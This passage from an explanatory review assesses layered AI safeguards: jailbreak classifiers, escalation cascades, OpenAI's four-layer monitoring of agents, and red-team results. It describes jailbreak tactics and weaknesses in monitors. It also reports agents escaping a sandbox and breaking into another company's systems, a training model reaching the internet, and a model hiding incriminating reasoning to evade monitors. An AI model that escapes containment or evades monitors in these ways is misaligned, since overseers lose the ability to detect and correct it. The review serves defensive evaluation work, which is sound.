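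Permission limits and guards can each stop attacks that the other misses, because they fail for different reasons. An attacker can't persuade a sandbox to open a connection, and an AI judge may notice a secret in an upload that the sandbox's rules allow. For the agent that sends status reports, a developer could block every address but one and accept only a fixed set of status messages. If the report also has to include comments in the agent's own words, a guard still has to read them.

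## What developers and outside testers report about deployed safeguards

Most of the guards described so far protected test systems, and many of those ran on small or old models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish results for the much stronger guards on their own products. They usually report the strength of one guard, or the number of attacks that got past the whole chain. Figures for how often a later guard catches what an earlier one missed are much harder to find.

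### Anthropic's guards against weapons questions

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a pair of guards against jailbreaks, which the company tested on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One guard checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic expected each guard to make up for the other's weaknesses. The output guard stops many common jailbreaks, and the input guard can block prompts that try to get around the output guard.

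Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that this pair refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it hard to deploy. They also found attacks that neither guard had enough evidence to catch alone, because one saw only the prompt and the other only the answer. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless text, and the input guard did not recognise it. Others had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only alongside the prompt.

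Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% and 32.3% under two such attacks. The difference between those two figures worries the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic replaced its input and output guards with one guard that reads the whole exchange. It checks the prompt, then keeps checking the reply in the context of the prompt as the model writes.

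*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental pipeline that takes the opposite approach. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, hid the prompt from their output guard because a prompt that had fooled the input guard might also fool a later guard that read it. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different attacks. Hiding the prompt protects the output guard from text aimed at it, while showing the prompt helps it interpret a disguised reply. A developer could use one guard of each kind. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but chose a simpler design.

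Cunningham and colleagues compared their designs by offering bounties to red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many scoring criteria as an unguarded model's answer. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions.

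| Guards | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard and output guard | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 67% |
| One guard that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 100% |
| A small guard that escalates to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 19% |

The single guard had about half the vulnerability rate of the original pair, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally easy to beat, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the single guard about one time in four. The designs also protected different models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. Attacks that worked on all eight questions took longer to find against the single guard. Red-teamers found four against the original pair, after 27 hours on average, and one against the single guard, after 100 hours.

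The design in the last row is an escalation cascade, in which the larger guard reads only about 10% of traffic. Anthropic set the small guard to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, even if it also flagged many harmless exchanges. By contrast, the cascade that Majhi and colleagues tested escalated only uncertain cases.

Even a cautious first guard can only add to the misses of the second, because the second never sees the attacks that the first clears. If the small guard clears 2% of attacks and the larger one misses 5% of those it receives, 6.9% get through. The cascade still matched the single guard's vulnerability rate, which suggests the small guard cleared few attacks that the larger one would have stopped. But the larger guard also came from a newer model, which could have hidden some loss, and Anthropic had changed the questions and the bounties. Expert red-teamers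 outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find strategies that worked across the questions.

In Anthropic's final design, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a probe combined with a separate classifier. This design costs about one-fortieth as much as the single guard. If the original pair's 23% overhead is the right starting point, it adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. When Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false refusal rate could be lower. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a strategy that produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

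All of these results are for the whole system, so they show that it is hard to beat, but not how many harmful exchanges one part caught after another missed them. The closest evidence on overlap comes from a test on fixed jailbreaks, where probes and separate classifiers seemed to detect different signs of harm and worked better together than alone. That advantage may not hold against an attacker who adapts to both. Combining two scores into one verdict also differs from giving each guard a veto, because a low score from one can offset a high score from the other.

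Google DeepMind has developed a similar cascade for requests related to cyberattacks. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, DeepMind's probes read only the user's input, and known jailbreaks still got past every method tested more than 1% of the time. This result, too, is for each method as a whole.

### OpenAI's screening of biological requests

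OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests and adds a two-stage monitor in case they don't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that fast classifiers, some of which use the model's activations, first check whether a conversation concerns biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. If any classifier flags the conversation, it goes to a language model that compares the response with a list of threats and can block it. The monitor is therefore an escalation cascade, but a harmful conversation avoids the second stage only if every classifier misses it.

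OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", an aim developers rarely state. But separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software.

OpenAI measured the model and the monitor on different examples, so the published results do not establish whether a later checker catches the harmful requests an earlier one missed. This table covers only the model.

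| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk, safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use, safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless, not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

OpenAI reports the combined performance of the monitor's two stages on a separate set of difficult conversations, some from real traffic, some from its investigations team, and some synthetic. The combined figure does not show how many harmful conversations the fast classifiers failed to escalate, or how many of the model's own misses the monitor would catch.

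When the earlier guard is very strong, it takes many test requests to measure how often a later checker catches its misses. Astra gave an unsafe response to only about 0.2% of the severe requests. At that rate, OpenAI would need about 17,500 distinct severe requests to collect the 35 misses needed to support a claim that the later checker catches 90% of what the earlier guard misses.

Jailbreak tests would produce misses much faster. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, about 410 distinct prompts would produce 35 misses. OpenAI could then run the monitor on those 35 responses and publish the share it blocked.

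SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share it missed was about half as large. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The whole system refused 82.9% of requests in this test, while the model alone responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests in OpenAI's. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tests used different requests and standards. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio also noted that the responses it didn't count as refusals varied in risk. The model's new training probably accounts for much of the improvement since Sol, but a test of the complete system can't measure that contribution separately.

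OpenAI may already have the records needed to better measure how often each stage of its safeguards catches harmful requests that earlier stages missed. It gave four private red-teaming companies access that showed which stage had blocked each attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which took into account how much prohibited help it unlocked and how far it weakened the model. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. If OpenAI published a count of attempts by stage, outsiders could calculate each stage's conditional catch rate under a serious attack.

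Strict guards also hinder people doing legitimate work. When asked to demonstrate that a security flaw was exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with its default safeguards and 92% under an access programme for vetted defenders.

A conditional catch rate would also need regular updates. OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that jailbreak resistance had regressed in two newer models. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries in response.

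### Separate results for an agent's successive checks

Among developers of agent products, Anthropic comes closest to reporting what each check does with the cases it receives, in its figures for Claude Code's auto mode. Its published rates imply that the second check, which reviews the actions a fast filter flags, cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms. The second check also wrongly cleared about 11% of the real overreaching actions and about 4% of the synthetic attempts to leak data that the filter had correctly flagged.

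These conditional rates measure how many of the filter's catches the second check discards, not how many of the filter's misses it recovers. For a cascade, these rates are more useful, as long as the developer also reports the filter's own miss rate, as Anthropic does.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring of agents that may deceive people, exceed their authority or manipulate tests. The monitoring has four successive stages, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains in some detail:

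- Layer 0 consists of probes, which OpenAI has set to catch as much as possible at the price of some false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read more of the history and run code to examine the evidence.
- Layer 3, used for sensitive work, compares the agent's transcript with outside evidence such as network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

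Most of this is an escalation cascade, but OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, explains that the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

The sample does little to protect the system, because about 95% of what the probes clear goes unreviewed. It is mainly useful for estimating how many problems the probes miss. If Layer 1 finds four real problems in the sample, the probes have probably cleared about 80 that Layer 1 would have flagged. The estimate is rough when problems are rare. If the probes clear 20 serious incidents in a month, there is a 36% chance that a 5% sample contains none. The sample also cannot reveal problems that both the probes and Layer 1 miss.

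OpenAI sends traffic from its most advanced training runs and from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, directly to Layer 1 without screening it with the probes. It could properly measure the overlap between the two checks by also running the probes on this traffic, without acting on their results, and counting how many of Layer 1's findings the probes would have cleared.

OpenAI's public statement about the system gives detection times for two incidents but no catch rates. In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors for that test, though they might have caught the escape. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.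 Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of this replay.

The other incident is stronger evidence because the monitors were running at the time. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. A later layer clearly caught what an earlier one missed, but this is only one incident, and the model had already reached the internet when the alert came.

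OpenAI had analysts from the research groups METR and Redwood Research test its safeguards for three weeks, and they found several vulnerabilities, according to *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна.

The monitoring of customers' agents is less thorough. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor steps in, because the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action for approval. For some API requests, the system can send an alert but can't pause the conversation. NDTV Profit adds that OpenAI doesn't routinely pass flagged cases from customers to its human reviewers.

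These layers may also fail together because the monitors rely partly on the reasoning that the agent writes, and an agent that has decided to misbehave can try to hide the evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told Astra to evade the internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on certain sabotage tasks. In the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI reports that the newer Astra is even better at this in some tests.

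These tests mostly measure what a model can do when instructed, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. Even so, a monitor's catch rate on ordinary mistakes may be a poor guide to how well it catches deliberate concealment. The network logs in Layer 3 should help, because the agent doesn't write them as part of its reasoning. But Layer 3 investigates cases that earlier layers have escalated, so if an agent deceives Layer 1, its case may never reach Layer 3.

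### Four layers with changing roles

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) places this monitoring in a plan with four layers: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects the others to prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert someone. A sandbox doesn't evaluate content, and a monitor may only raise an alarm after the activity has happened, so not all of these layers are guards.

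Under the plan, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and it cuts frontier training off from the live internet. When employees start using the model, it gains access to the internet, internal code and workplace messages. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. A conditional catch rate measured during training therefore wouldn't apply to internal use, because the sandbox no longer blocks many of the same actions.

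OpenAI continuously tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to IT之家, a central control can now stop a research job from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. Detection took up to 15 minutes in September, so faster detection would probably prevent more harm than a faster stop.

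The November account gives reasons for having several layers, and the two incidents support those reasons. It assesses whether the layers together are sufficient at each stage. That is a sensible assessment for a release decision, but outsiders cannot learn from it how often one layer catches what another misses.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of safeguards on four leading models. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tried them on each model with harmful requests about weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in one area of risk.

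| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate search cost for one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Random search alone found 63 of the jailbreaks on Grok and 18 of those on Gemini, so even an attacker with little skill could have found one. The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's own tools. For Claude and GPT, the costs are only lower limits because the search found no jailbreaks. If these attacks were a fair sample of their kind, no successes in 1,500 attempts would mean that fewer than about one in 500 works.

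FAR.AI credits the two strong results to several independent layers, all of which would have to fail at once. Anthropic and OpenAI do use several layers, which may be part of the explanation. But FAR.AI tested whole systems, so its results don't show how much any one layer contributed or whether the layers are independent. A single very strong guard could produce the same zero. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one guard model did almost as well on its own as the chain of seven.

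The comparison also left out more complex attacks that respond to the system's behaviour, which can do much better. The pipeline built by McKenzie and colleagues stopped every standard attack on its most harmful request set, but let through 71% of attacks that targeted its parts in turn. The attacker in that test could tell which part had blocked an attempt. A developer can make this harder by returning the same refusal whichever guard acted, but this is only a partial defence, because attacks prepared without any access to the target pipeline still succeeded 33% of the time.
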